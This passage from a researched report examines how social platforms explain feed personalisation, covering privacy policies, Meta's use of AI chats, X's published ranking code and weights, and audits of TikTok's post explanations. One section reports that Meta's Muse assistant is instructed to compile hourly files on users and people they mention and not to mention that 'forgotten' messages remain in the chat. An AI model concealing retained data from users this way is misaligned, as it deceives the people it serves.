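| Inference | Its systems "assess and understand your interests and your preferences" | Whether it now has them down as interested in back pain |
| Result | It personalises features and content, including the Instagram feed | How much the 40 seconds counted compared with a like |
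| Storage | It keeps data as long as it needs them, which it decides case by case | When the record disappears |

Meta clearly explains what it uses data for, but it describes how it draws inferences from that data only in general terms that apply to all users. Its separate page about the Instagram feed is more specific and lists time spent among the signs that a user will enjoy a post, but it gives no weights either.

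Naidu found that in December 2025 Meta removed the factors that influence the Facebook feed from the policy, along with the links for managing the feed. The same revision removed details of the information used to choose ads. Facebook users can still find information on other pages about how the feed is ranked.

### Comparing old policies with new ones

A single version of a company's policy does not show what has changed. Fabio Morreale, Matt Bartlett and Gauri Prabhakar, of the University of Auckland's schools of music and law, therefore read successive versions of the privacy policies and terms of use of Spotify and the dating app Tinder, going back about a decade. They wanted to know how much an outsider could work out about the recommender systems from the legal texts alone. They published the results in 2022, and the university summarises them in *What Spotify and Tinder aren't telling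 us*.

In 2012 Spotify's policy covered the songs a user played, the playlists they created and basic details such as email address, age, gender and location. By 2021 it also allowed the company to collect photos, voice data and background sound. Some of this growth may reflect fuller disclosure, since the GDPR began to apply between those years. The 2021 policy shows that Spotify wanted permission to collect background sound, but not that it records any.

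The most useful finding was in Spotify's terms of use, where the company had added that its selection and placement of content "may be influenced by commercial considerations, including agreements with third parties". At the same time, Spotify was describing a playlist as made just for the listener from music they already loved. Morreale suspected that the company was also favouring labels that held its shares, but could not confirm this from the documents. The clause allows paid influence on recommendations but does not show whether any particular song benefited.

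The method yielded less for Tinder. The company had previously said that it matched people using "desirability scores", but Bartlett complained that its terms of use did not explain how matching worked. Such a score is a judgement about a person, based largely on how other users respond to them, so it would not appear in a list of what they had typed in or done.

News publishers were no clearer a few years earlier. *Explanations of news personalisation across countries and media types* (Bastian, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2020) covers 12 newspapers, four each from Brazil, the Netherlands and Russia, half of them quality titles and half popular. In September 2018 the researchers checked each website for personalisation and coded its privacy policy on seven points, including the data collected, the purposes and the processing.

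Bastian and colleagues chose only newspapers that visibly offered some kind of personalisation, yet half of the policies did not mention it. In some cases the personalisation may have been only a subscription to a topic or author, which needs little explaining. The policies that did mention it seldom distinguished personalised news from personalised ads. Most of the publishers listed the data they collected and why, and ten of the twelve cited improving their services. But none described whether or how it profiled readers. Bastian and colleagues concluded that readers were not told what happened between the collection of their data and the selection of the stories they were shown.

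The Dutch newspapers gave the fullest information on storage periods and readers' rights, both of which the GDPR requires companies to disclose. The GDPR also applied to how Dutch publishers explained profiling, but it had much less effect there. The comparison is exploratory because it covers four newspapers per country, and Brazil has since brought its own data protection law into force.

Open Terms Archive now does continuously what the Auckland team did once. Its software downloads companies' published terms at regular intervals, removes menus and other clutter, and saves a new version whenever the text changes. Staff and volunteers then write up the important changes. One collection covers 80 documents from 20 social media services, and another covers 28 from 12 generative AI services.

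Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) examined how YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok told American users about policy changes between August and December 2025. Companies often gave notice of significant changes but rarely asked for consent or offered a way to refuse. The worst case was LinkedIn's use of members' data to train AI, which the company had not announced to Americans even in the policy itself. The sample was small, and at least one classification looks too lenient. Open Terms Archive credits YouTube with at least 30 days' notice of its plan to estimate users' ages by machine learning, but the dates in the study are 15 days apart.

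### Conversations with AI assistants

Several platforms now run chatbots alongside their feeds, and what people type into them is a new source of data for personalisation. A single question may reveal a lot about someone, such as that they have a bad knee, plan to run a race in May and have a husband who thinks they should stop running.

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's voice and text conversations with its AI features to personalise content and ads from 16 December. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta started notifying users on 7 October. In *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December*, Wang (2025) reported for Reuters that the UK, the EU and South Korea were excluded and that users elsewhere could not opt out, although the change affected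 only people who used Meta AI. A privacy manager at Meta told Reuters that the company was still building the first features to use the data.

Meta does not use what people tell the assistant about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show them ads. It uses WhatsApp conversations with the assistant across its other apps only if the user has linked the accounts.

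Meta's first limit applies to ads but not to posts and videos. To personalise its products, though not its ads, Meta's policy allows it to use specially protected information that people choose to provide. If someone asks Meta AI about depression, Meta has therefore promised not to use the conversation to show them ads for antidepressants, but it has not promised to avoid filling their feed with videos about depression. The data Meta lists also includes information that "you or others" exchange with its AI, so a person who has never used the assistant can still appear in the data because a friend asked it for advice about them.

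The exclusion of Europe probably reflects the law more than Europeans' tastes. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) compares how companies introduced such changes in different places. LinkedIn, for example, let members in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong opt out when it extended AI training to their data in 2025. A coalition of 36 civil society organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend Meta's use of chatbot data for advertising.

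People in the EU and UK can also object to Meta using their information for its AI. Cole (2026) reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that two Instagram users had filled in Meta's form, which asks for a reason, and received approval by email. Cole, whose accounts are American, could see the option only when she connected through London. Even then, she got a message that the form was unavailable in her region.

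OpenAI and Google have moved in the same direction, though their statements are harder to follow. OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a person's past conversations in April 2025, first for paying subscribers, and began testing ads in the US in early 2026. By May it had deleted a sentence denying that it processed personal data for targeted advertising, according to Somantix Ledger (2026), a newsletter that uses language models to compare versions of company policies before a person edits the results. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI now acknowledges advertising based on people's activity across different companies' services.

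Google announced in November 2025 that a research tool in its Gemini assistant could draw on users' Gmail, Drive and Chat. A few months later, ConductAtlas (2026) found that Google had removed its explanation of how users could let Gemini personalise answers with data from connected apps. ConductAtlas could not tell whether Google had removed the feature or only the description.

Meta tells users that Muse, its newest assistant, "remembers what matters most to you", which leaves out much of what Muse is instructed to record. Muse is a personal agent that can read a user's email and messages, and Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reported that Meta had made privacy a selling point for it. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) drew on the assistant's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. The instructions require Muse to update files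 every hour on the user and the people they mention, whether or not those people use Muse. The files cover disputes and alliances within the user's social group, and Muse is also told to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud".

A Meta spokesperson did not dispute this account. The company says it does not share the data with its advertising system, and that it uses what agents learn about users in general to improve the product only after removing identifying details. Users can ask the assistant to forget things, but the original message may stay in the chat, and the assistant is instructed not to mention that. Meta deserves some credit for letting people read files that most companies would keep to themselves, even if few people will ever open them.

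### The problem with inferences

Muse's files are unusual because they show people the inferences made about them. Ordinary privacy policies are weakest on inferences. Meta's main policy has headings for activity, connections, devices and outside partners, but none for what the company infers from them. Its US notice has one line on inferences, covering information "derived from other Personal Information", which could include preferences and interests. That line is probably there because California's privacy law counts inferences drawn to build a profile as personal information.

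Some companies are more specific. Snap gives the example of a dog in a saved photo, and X lists interests, age and gender among the things it infers. Netflix said in 2021 that its recommendations do not rely on inferred characteristics such as gender or race, a rare case of a company telling people what it does not infer.

Omitting inferences matters because they can be more sensitive than the data they come from. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88 per cent of the time, and it was almost as accurate with pairs of Democrats and Republicans. Few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay, so the model relied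 on weaker clues that would not look sensitive in a policy.

European law now protects some inferred data. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as the name of a spouse, count as sensitive. Meta's wording is narrower because it refers to specially protected information "that you choose to provide". That leaves out a health problem inferred from someone watching a video about back pain to the end.

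Inferences are also often wrong, especially about uncommon traits. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 users have a certain illness, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those who have it and 80 per cent of those who do not. It flags 40 of the 50 who are ill, but also 190 of the 950 who are well, so only about 17 per cent of the 230 people it flags have the illness. A service might still profit from showing all 230 the same videos, because it aims for clicks or viewing time and needs only occasional hits. The 190 who are well get a feed based on a false inference about their health that they cannot see.

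There is some evidence of how users see such errors. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019), a Pew Research Center survey of 963 American adults, directed Facebook users to the page listing the interests the company had assigned to them for advertising. Of these users, 59 per cent thought the list described them at least somewhat accurately and 27 per cent thought it did not. The survey is old and concerned ads. It was possible only because Facebook showed users the list, and there is no equivalent for the predictions that order a feed.

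Companies can explain an inference and let users challenge it when the company has a reason to do so. When YouTube began estimating the ages of American users in August 2025, it told them that the system might treat them as under 18 and that they could prove otherwise with an identity document. The estimate had visible consequences, such as restrictions on what users could watch, so YouTube had to expect complaints. Users rarely complain about a wrong guess that only changes the order of their videos, because they seldom find out about it.

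### What people find when they ask for their data

In the EU, people can find out more than a platform's general explanations contain by requesting their own records. Article 15 of the GDPR requires a company to give people a copy of their personal data, which includes inferences according to the EDPB's guidelines. Article 20 gives a separate right to take data to another service. European regulators interpret it to cover data that people provided and data that the service observed, but not data that it inferred. The download buttons in many apps work more like Article 20 than Article 15, so users may get a long list of the videos they watched without learning what the service inferred from it.

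Platforms' answers to access requests can be as general as their policies. The Swedish data protection authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, in June 2023. Spotify had given people their data but had not explained clearly enough how it used the data. The privacy group noyb had complained about the company in 2019.

In a second complaint, filed with the Austrian regulator in December 2025, noyb said that a TikTok user had asked for their data and learned only after repeated requests that TikTok held information about their activity in other apps, including the gay dating app Grindr. According to noyb, TikTok's download tool had supplied only the data that the company considered most relevant. These are allegations, but if they are right, a phrase such as "information from partners" covered something as private as a person's use of a gay dating app.

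Researchers can learn more by collecting many people's records through data donation studies, in which volunteers download their own histories and share them. Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used such histories to estimate that between a third and a half of the first thousand videos a person saw reflected TikTok's predictions about their interests. A TikTok user who reads that the company recommends "more relevant content" would probably guess a higher share.

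Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) analysed the videos themselves in *Counting How the Seconds Count*. They recruited 68 TikTok users on a university campus and online, watched them browse for two ten-minute sessions, and collected donated histories covering more than 2.65 million videos. A vision-language model, which can process pictures, sound and text, produced a mathematical description of each video's content. The researchers used these descriptions to group similar videos and follow the groups through each person's history.

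Masood and colleagues found that users spent much of each day on a few topics, but the topics changed often. Feeds became more individual over time instead of drifting towards whatever was popular. Recommendations did not reflect what a user had just done, contrary to a common belief that a like or a share immediately changes what comes next. TikTok lists likes among its data without indicating how quickly a signal takes effect, so a reader could easily draw the same mistaken conclusion.

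The histories also have limits. People who volunteer months of their viewing history may differ from those who refuse, and Masood and colleagues finished collecting data before TikTok's US business changed hands in January 2026. The researchers could use the videos' content to predict, with 70 per cent accuracy, whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a recommended video. TikTok makes its own predictions for every video it considers, but does not include them in the history users can download.

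## How platforms explain the ranking, and whether the explanations are true

TikTok does not show people the predictions it makes about them, and neither do the other large services. Anyone who wants to know why one video came before another has to rely on the company's own account. Researchers have found that platforms' explanations of their ranking systems leave out the parts that decide the order, and that some of the reasons platforms attach to single posts cannot be true.

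### What the law asks platforms to explain

Under Article 27 of the DSA, platforms must name their most significant ranking criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. According to the law's preamble, the aim is for people to understand how the system affects what they see and how they can influence it.

The article does not specify how to measure which criteria are "most significant", and different methods give different answers. In the worked example earlier, replies had the largest weight, but completed views contributed far more to the winning post's score. A company could defend naming either one, or naming watch history instead, since it helps to produce all the predictions.

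*DSA decoded # 10*, by the law firm Freshfields, takes a narrow view of the duty, under which platforms need not describe every parameter or explain how they weight individual ones. Even on this view, a company that lists its parameters in no particular order falls short, because it cannot give reasons for their relative importance without stating what that importance is.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires platforms to put the explanation in their terms and conditions. *Navigating the Digital Services Act* (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024) found that Instagram and TikTok explained their ranking on separate pages and only linked to them from their terms, which it suggested might breach Article 27. Meta still keeps its detailed accounts of the Instagram feed and Explore on separate pages, and TikTok directs readers to its Help Center for current information. Readers may well prefer a help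 page to a contract clause, but the DSA's duty to tell users about significant changes applies to the terms. A company that puts the description elsewhere can therefore argue that it may rewrite it without telling users.

Smaller platforms need not offer a feed without profiling, and they have to let users switch between ranking options only if they have more than one. This gives them a reason to keep just one, and Reviglio and Fabbri expect that few will take on the extra work of adding a second.

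### Four accounts of ranking

Meta began publishing what it calls system cards in June 2023, starting with 22 for Facebook and Instagram. Each covers one AI system, such as the one that orders the Instagram feed, and lists the signals it uses. Reviglio and Fabbri considered Instagram's cards detailed enough for users to see how their behaviour might change what they are shown. Meta does not explain in the cards how it weighs one predicted reaction against another.

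Meta's clearest statement about the relative importance of ranking signals is a May 2023 blog post by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. He listed four kinds of signal for the main feed "roughly in order of importance", starting with the user's own activity and ending with their history of interacting with the person who posted. He also named the five actions that Instagram looks at most closely: spending a few seconds on a post, commenting, liking, sharing and tapping the profile photo. This is close to what Article 27 requires, although Mosseri published it on a company blog and not in the terms.

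In its introduction to the For You feed, TikTok describes five steps: selecting videos, predicting reactions, ranking, removing videos that are too alike, and applying extra rules. One of these rules excludes videos from users under 16. The predictions include whether the user will finish a video, skip it, tap its soundtrack or spend a certain time on it. TikTok also says in its Help Center that, for most users, interactions such as time spent watching generally weigh more than other factors.

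TikTok first defines a video's score as an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with it, but by the ranking step it describes the same score as the likelihood that the user will "enjoy" it. Someone who comments on a video because it made them furious has interacted with it but probably hasn't enjoyed it.

YouTube has been more open about this difficulty. In a 2021 blog post, Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering, explained that the company surveys some viewers about videos they have watched and counts only four- and five-star answers as "valued" watch time. A model then predicts how everyone else would have answered. Goodrow also wrote that the weight of a signal depends on the person. If someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate badly, YouTube's system learns to give their shares less weight.

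X describes its ranking mainly to programmers. In the notes that accompany its code, X lists 15 actions that its model predicts, from likes to reports, and gives the formula that adds up the predictions.

| Service | Signals | Order of importance | Weights | What a high score means, in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | Listed separately for each AI system | Rough order for Instagram, in a blog post | Not published | More value for the user |
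| TikTok | Interactions, follows, region, language, device, details of the video | Interactions generally come first | Not published | The user is likelier to enjoy the video |
| YouTube | Clicks, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes | Differs from person to person | Not published | Watching that the viewer values |
| X | The user's past engagement and the accounts they follow | Can be worked out from the weights | Published in August 2026 | The post is more relevant |

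Most of these statements are too general for anyone to prove false, but an outsider can sometimes show that a company has left something out. None of TikTok's five steps covers "heating", the practice in which staff push chosen videos into people's feeds. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute noticed that Twitter's page for its paid subscription advertised higher placement for subscribers' replies but did not mention that Twitter also raised the scores of their ordinary posts, which the institute thought mattered much more. The institute knew about the boost because Twitter had just published its code.

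### What X's code revealed in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, renamed X that July, released much of the code behind its For You feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". No platform of that size had published so much of its ranking system, so X is the best test of whether fuller disclosure leads to better explanations.

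The first reactions were mixed. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who called the release "a political declaration" in the form of a code repository. CSMaP, New York University's centre for the study of social media and politics, called it transparency theatre, partly because of Musk's changes at the time to the interface that researchers had used to collect Twitter data. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing found no sign that the published parts were inauthentic, but described them as heavily redacted and incomplete, and argued that outsiders also needed the model's features, parameters and data.

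Messing did find some weights, in a document that accompanied a second set of files. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much. Many people treated these figures as a guide to getting noticed. They are now out of date, and even in 2023 they were hard to interpret because, as in the invented example, replies are much rarer than likes.

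Twitter multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by two for viewers who did not follow the subscriber and by four for viewers who did. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned against concluding that subscribers reached two to four times as many people. A higher score moves a post up the feed, more people react to it, and those reactions affect its score in turn, so the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. Only Twitter could measure that gain by running experiments.

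### An audit of the 2025 code

X's next major update to this code, in September 2025, added about 65,000 lines, bringing the total to roughly 615,000. It also built Grok, X's large language model, into moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated code to see how much an outsider could learn from code alone. Such audits are rare. Their paper cites a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which, a study of news apps, inspected source code.

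X's release has 615,000 lines of code, too many to usefully read from start to finish, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished timeline. They traced each decision to whatever produced it, until the trail ended in published code or left the release. They also checked whether the live product used each component. X had left old code in place, including 36 references to settings that the release no longer defines. Without this check, the researchers would have reported those settings as secrets.

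They sorted what they found into four tiers.

| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III. Interface only | That X makes a decision, and what comes out of it | The labels Grok attaches to posts |
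| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

To show how the tiers combine, they followed a paying subscriber's reply as the system ranked it for someone who does not follow that subscriber. The release includes the age limit, but the system uses a database outside the release to check whether the author pays, and a model that X did not publish predicts 15 reactions. X adds up these predictions using weights that are set elsewhere, so the published values are all zero. The code then cuts the score by a quarter because the viewer does not follow the author, and cuts the remainder by a quarter because the post is a reply, leaving 56 per cent of the original score. X can change both reductions without changing the code.

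Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where live code depends on something X did not publish. These include the ranking model, the 30 weights, the switches that turn parts of the system on and off, and the definitions of Grok's labels. The parts that decide which posts people see, and in what order, were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the release shows where to look but not what X's system does, which they think could help researchers who request data under the DSA.

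Three of their findings bear on what X tells its users.

- **Paid accounts.** The explicit boosts of 2023 are gone or sit in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still receives the information that an author pays, and it may use it to raise or lower the score. In 2023 an outsider could read off the multiplier. In 2025 there was no multiplier to read.
- **Evergreen posts.** Some posts have extra routes into people's feeds. X's code does not reveal who selects them or how, and the routes in the For You feed are off by default. If X does use them, Bekavac and Mayer think they would plausibly count among the main parameters under Article 27.
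- **Political labels.** When the Grok layer is on, it labels each post's political leaning, with values that include left, right and neutral. A comment in the code says that X uses the label only for measurement, and nothing in the release contradicts this. But the system can also log how many posts of each kind a particular viewer received. That log is off by default, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned it on.

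All this describes the published code, which may differ from the code X runs. Musk said in 2023 that the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but by the time of the audit the repository had received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025.

### X publishes its weights

X had by then started a second, rewritten repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Musk announced it in January 2026 and, according to PPC Land, promised a new release every four weeks with notes for developers. In the new system a single model, adapted from Grok, predicts every reaction. In May X added a small trained version that outsiders could run, but it still did not publish the weights. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann judged the rewritten code less transparent than it first appeared,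 because a learned model had replaced readable rules.

X published its ranking weights on 13 August. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, estimated that the release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for a Russian security site, writes that X released the weights it uses in production along with the code that trains and runs the ranking model. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, and a reply or quotation 5. Copying the link to a post counts 20, the most of any ordinary action. Blocking the author counts −31.2, "not interested" −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

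Readers misunderstood these numbers within a day. They divided 234 by 0.5 and began to spread the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August X's developers added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. X says a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. By that figure, the average post loses less than half as much from possible reports as it gains from possible likes.

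The following table shows the effect with X's weights and invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | X's weight | Invented probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.0100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 |

Likes, replies and copied links contribute equally here, though their weights differ by a factor of up to 40. Explaining X's feed in a sentence would require the typical probabilities as well as the weights, but X has published only the weights and a rough remark about reports. The weights also go out of date quickly. A reply now has ten times the weight of a like, down from 27 times in Messing's figures.

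X then adjusts the total score using more numbers that people chose. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. Further posts by the same author lose some of their score, but never more than three-quarters. X also lifts some posts by authors with few followers towards roughly fifteenth place in the feed, if the posts are less than a day old and few people have seen them. Some of these adjustments depend on which experiment a user is in, so two people may get different rules.

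These details don't fit well with X's own summary. In its May notes, X wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and that the Grok-based model "does all the heavy lifting". That may be a fair description of the predictions, but it is a poor description of the ranking, because people decided that a copied link counts as much as 40 likes.

X also introduced a tool called Under the Hood, which gives some users a file listing the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts in the past month. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, have posted at least ten times in the previous month. *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in September the tool began including restrictions that result from local laws.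 The tool can help authors find out why other people are not seeing a post, but it gives readers no new information about why a post is in their own feed.

Nobody outside X can yet confirm that the published code is the code it runs. Musk pledged in July to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (*馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Bekavac and Mayer note that X's Help Center and transparency pages refer to the older repository, so users who follow X's official explanation will find the code without the weights.

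### Reasons attached to single posts

Very few people will read source code to find out why they were shown a video, but they may press a button that offers an explanation. Facebook added a "Why am I seeing this post?" feature in 2019, and TikTok began to explain individual videos in December 2022. TikTok's reasons include the user's likes, comments and searches, the accounts they follow, and what is popular in their region.

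In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues had already tested explanations of this kind for advertisements, using Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?". They recruited volunteers who installed a browser extension, and also bought ads aimed at them so they could compare the true targeting criteria with Facebook's explanations. They found the explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook tended to disclose only one of the attributes an advertiser had chosen, apparently the most common one. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a very common one for Facebook to show instead.

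Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran a comparable test on TikTok in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. Only TikTok has access to the true reasons for a recommendation, but the researchers could control the viewer's behaviour. They programmed automated accounts, called sockpuppets, and collected the videos TikTok showed each account, along with the attached explanations. They then compared each reason given with what the account had done and with the details of the video.

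Mousavi and colleagues found that many of the reasons TikTok gave for its recommendations were incompatible with an account's behaviour. For example, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of all the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", which may well be true but would not explain why one viewer's feed differs from another's.

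The 34 per cent figure comes from an automated account on one platform, and TikTok may have changed its explanations since. But it probably understates the problem, because the method can catch only impossible reasons. If an account had commented on a single cooking video, TikTok could attach the same explanation to a hundred unrelated videos, and the researchers would have had more trouble showing that it was wrong. A reason can also be true without affecting the ranking. For example, someone may have liked similar videos, but this one ranked first because the model predicted they would watch it twice.

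These errors probably have a mundane cause. A ranking score combines many predictions, each based on a long history, so no single sentence corresponds to it. A company that still wants to show a sentence can write a list of standard reasons and add a separate process to pick from them. Unless the company checks the chosen reasons against the user's record, some will be wrong, like the one about comments. TikTok could easily have checked whether an account had ever commented, but evidently did not.

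Users are badly placed to notice when an explanation is untrue. In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people how clear, useful and trustworthy they found descriptions of explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants were generally satisfied, although many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Those who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this difference was larger than any between the platforms or styles of explanation.

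Alam and colleagues conclude that better design will not be enough unless users also learn more about algorithms. That may be right, but the experiment measured only what people thought of the explanations. Participants could not check whether the explanations were true, so a clear, satisfying but false one would have scored well. In a 2019 experiment with 30 people, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that participants trusted an automated system about as much when its explanations carried no information as when they were real. High user ratings are therefore weak evidence that a platform is explaining its feed accurately.

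### What the EU's top court calls meaningful

Courts have started to define what counts as a proper explanation of an automated decision. In one case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract of about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked for the reasons under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

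The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

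Both styles of disclosure described above would have difficulty meeting this standard. X's repository contains the formula, which the court considered insufficient by itself. TikTok's five steps are easy to follow but include nothing about the person asking. "You commented on similar videos" is the right kind of explanation because it is short and personal, but it doesn't meet the standard if TikTok did not use those comments.

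The ruling applies to feeds only in part, because the right to an explanation depends on a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The EDPB does not rule this out for recommendations, but the order of videos in a feed will rarely qualify. People who post have a better chance. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had made such a decision when its systems automatically limited the visibility of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher who used his account professionally, and that X owed him an explanation. A video maker who depends on views for income could make a similar argument. Someone who only watches would have to show that the feed affected them to a comparable degree, which is hard to do without the information they are asking for.

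### The case for saying less

Companies give three main reasons for not explaining more: trade secrets, the danger that people will manipulate the system, and the complexity of the models.

Trade secrecy has legal weight. The DSA makes regulators consider trade secrets when researchers ask for internal data, and a 2019 EU law requires online marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters of their rankings but not their algorithms. Yet Article 27 of the DSA contains no exception for trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

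X's August release also weakens the commercial argument that a platform cannot publish its ranking weights and carry on. A rival that learned that X gives a copied link a weight of 20 would still lack X's users, their histories and the model trained on them. But X may have had less to lose than TikTok, whose recommendations are its main attraction, and one company's choice doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless.

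Manipulation is a more serious worry. When Meta introduced its system cards, its policy chief Nick Clegg wrote that the company had to avoid disclosing signals that would help people get round its defences. Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules and safety thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. People do react to published weights. Four days after X's release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice about how to work within the system.

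How much harm disclosure does depends on what a platform reveals. Creators were asking for likes long before anyone published a ranking weight, and a feed full of requests to copy the link would be tiresome but not dangerous. X also appears to have designed its system to limit how much people gain from knowing the rules. According to Antipov, a report affects ranking only if the post reached the person through their home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should achieve little. The boost for new authors looks easier to abuse, since anyone can open a new account. A spam filter's threshold is worth keeping secret because the filter stops working once spammers know it, but that reasoning does not apply to telling viewers that a feed favours posts they are likely to reply to.

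The models really are complex, and they are becoming more so. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in early 2026 that Meta was working on merging large language models with the systems that choose posts and ads. Bekavac and Mayer point out that when such a model labels posts, an auditor who runs it again on the same post may get a different label, so even publishing the model would not allow anyone to reproduce the original decision. YouTube's weights also differ from person to person, so no single list of them would be true of everyone.

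But only part of the system is complex. X's model is enormous, but its staff's choices about what to reward fit on half a page, and users would need to know those choices to judge whether the feed serves them. The court's suggestion about different data is harder to apply. A platform could remove one signal from a user's history, run the ranking again and report what changed. In a history of thousands of videos, removing one like would usually change nothing, so an accurate explanation would describe the effect of whole groups of signals, such as "without the running videos you watched in March, you would not have seen this". Producing these explanations takes extra computing for each request, although a platform would need to do it only for people who ask.

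Bekavac and Mayer propose that companies using language models to label posts publish the instructions they give the model and its accuracy for each kind of label. Most users would never read these details, but they could understand a sentence saying that a language model may label the politics of the posts they see. According to Bekavac and Mayer, X does not even tell users that this may happen.

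## What the settings promise and what they do

Anyone who presses a button labelled "Not interested" expects to see fewer posts like the one on the screen. Users can check roughly whether this happens by watching their feed afterwards. Researchers have tested this under controlled conditions on TikTok, and judges in Amsterdam have examined whether a setting on Facebook and Instagram complied with EU law.

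### Five kinds of setting

The large platforms offer similar controls under different names.

| Setting | What companies say it does | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling | Facebook and Instagram show posts from followed accounts, newest first; TikTok in the EU shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide | Whether the company goes on building a profile in the meantime |
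| "Not interested" | Instagram Explore will try to filter out similar posts | What counts as similar, and for how long |
| Topic controls | Instagram users type in what they want more or less of; TikTok users block chosen keywords | What happens to posts on the topic that avoid the word |
| Deleting history | YouTube users can remove videos from their watch history to change their recommendations | How much their remaining likes and subscriptions count |
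| Reset | TikTok shows a feed like that of a new account; Instagram clears its recommendations, which then become personal again with use | Which stored data come back into the ranking later |

Companies word these promises carefully. When Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, it said they would temporarily raise or lower the scores of similar posts. Instagram warns people who use its reset that it will keep their data, although a reset sounds as if it would delete that data.

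EU law requires only one of these settings, the feed without profiling, and only from the largest platforms. Because Article 38 of the DSA applies to each recommender system separately, Instagram needs such a feed for Reels, its short videos, as well as for its main feed. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to switch feeds at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the place where the posts appear. The feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows popular videos.

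### Testing "Not interested" on TikTok

TikTok has advised users that the best way to shape their For You feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". That makes watching the main control, but it doesn't cover what to do about a topic they have watched a lot and no longer want. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared skipping such videos with marking them "Not interested".

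The researchers ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones with newly created accounts. To give an account an interest, they had it search for a topic, watch 25 of the results and then go through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting. A language model used the text around each video to classify it as on or off topic. It agreed with human raters about 95 per cent of the time but missed roughly a fifth of the cooking videos, so the figures for cooking are probably too low.

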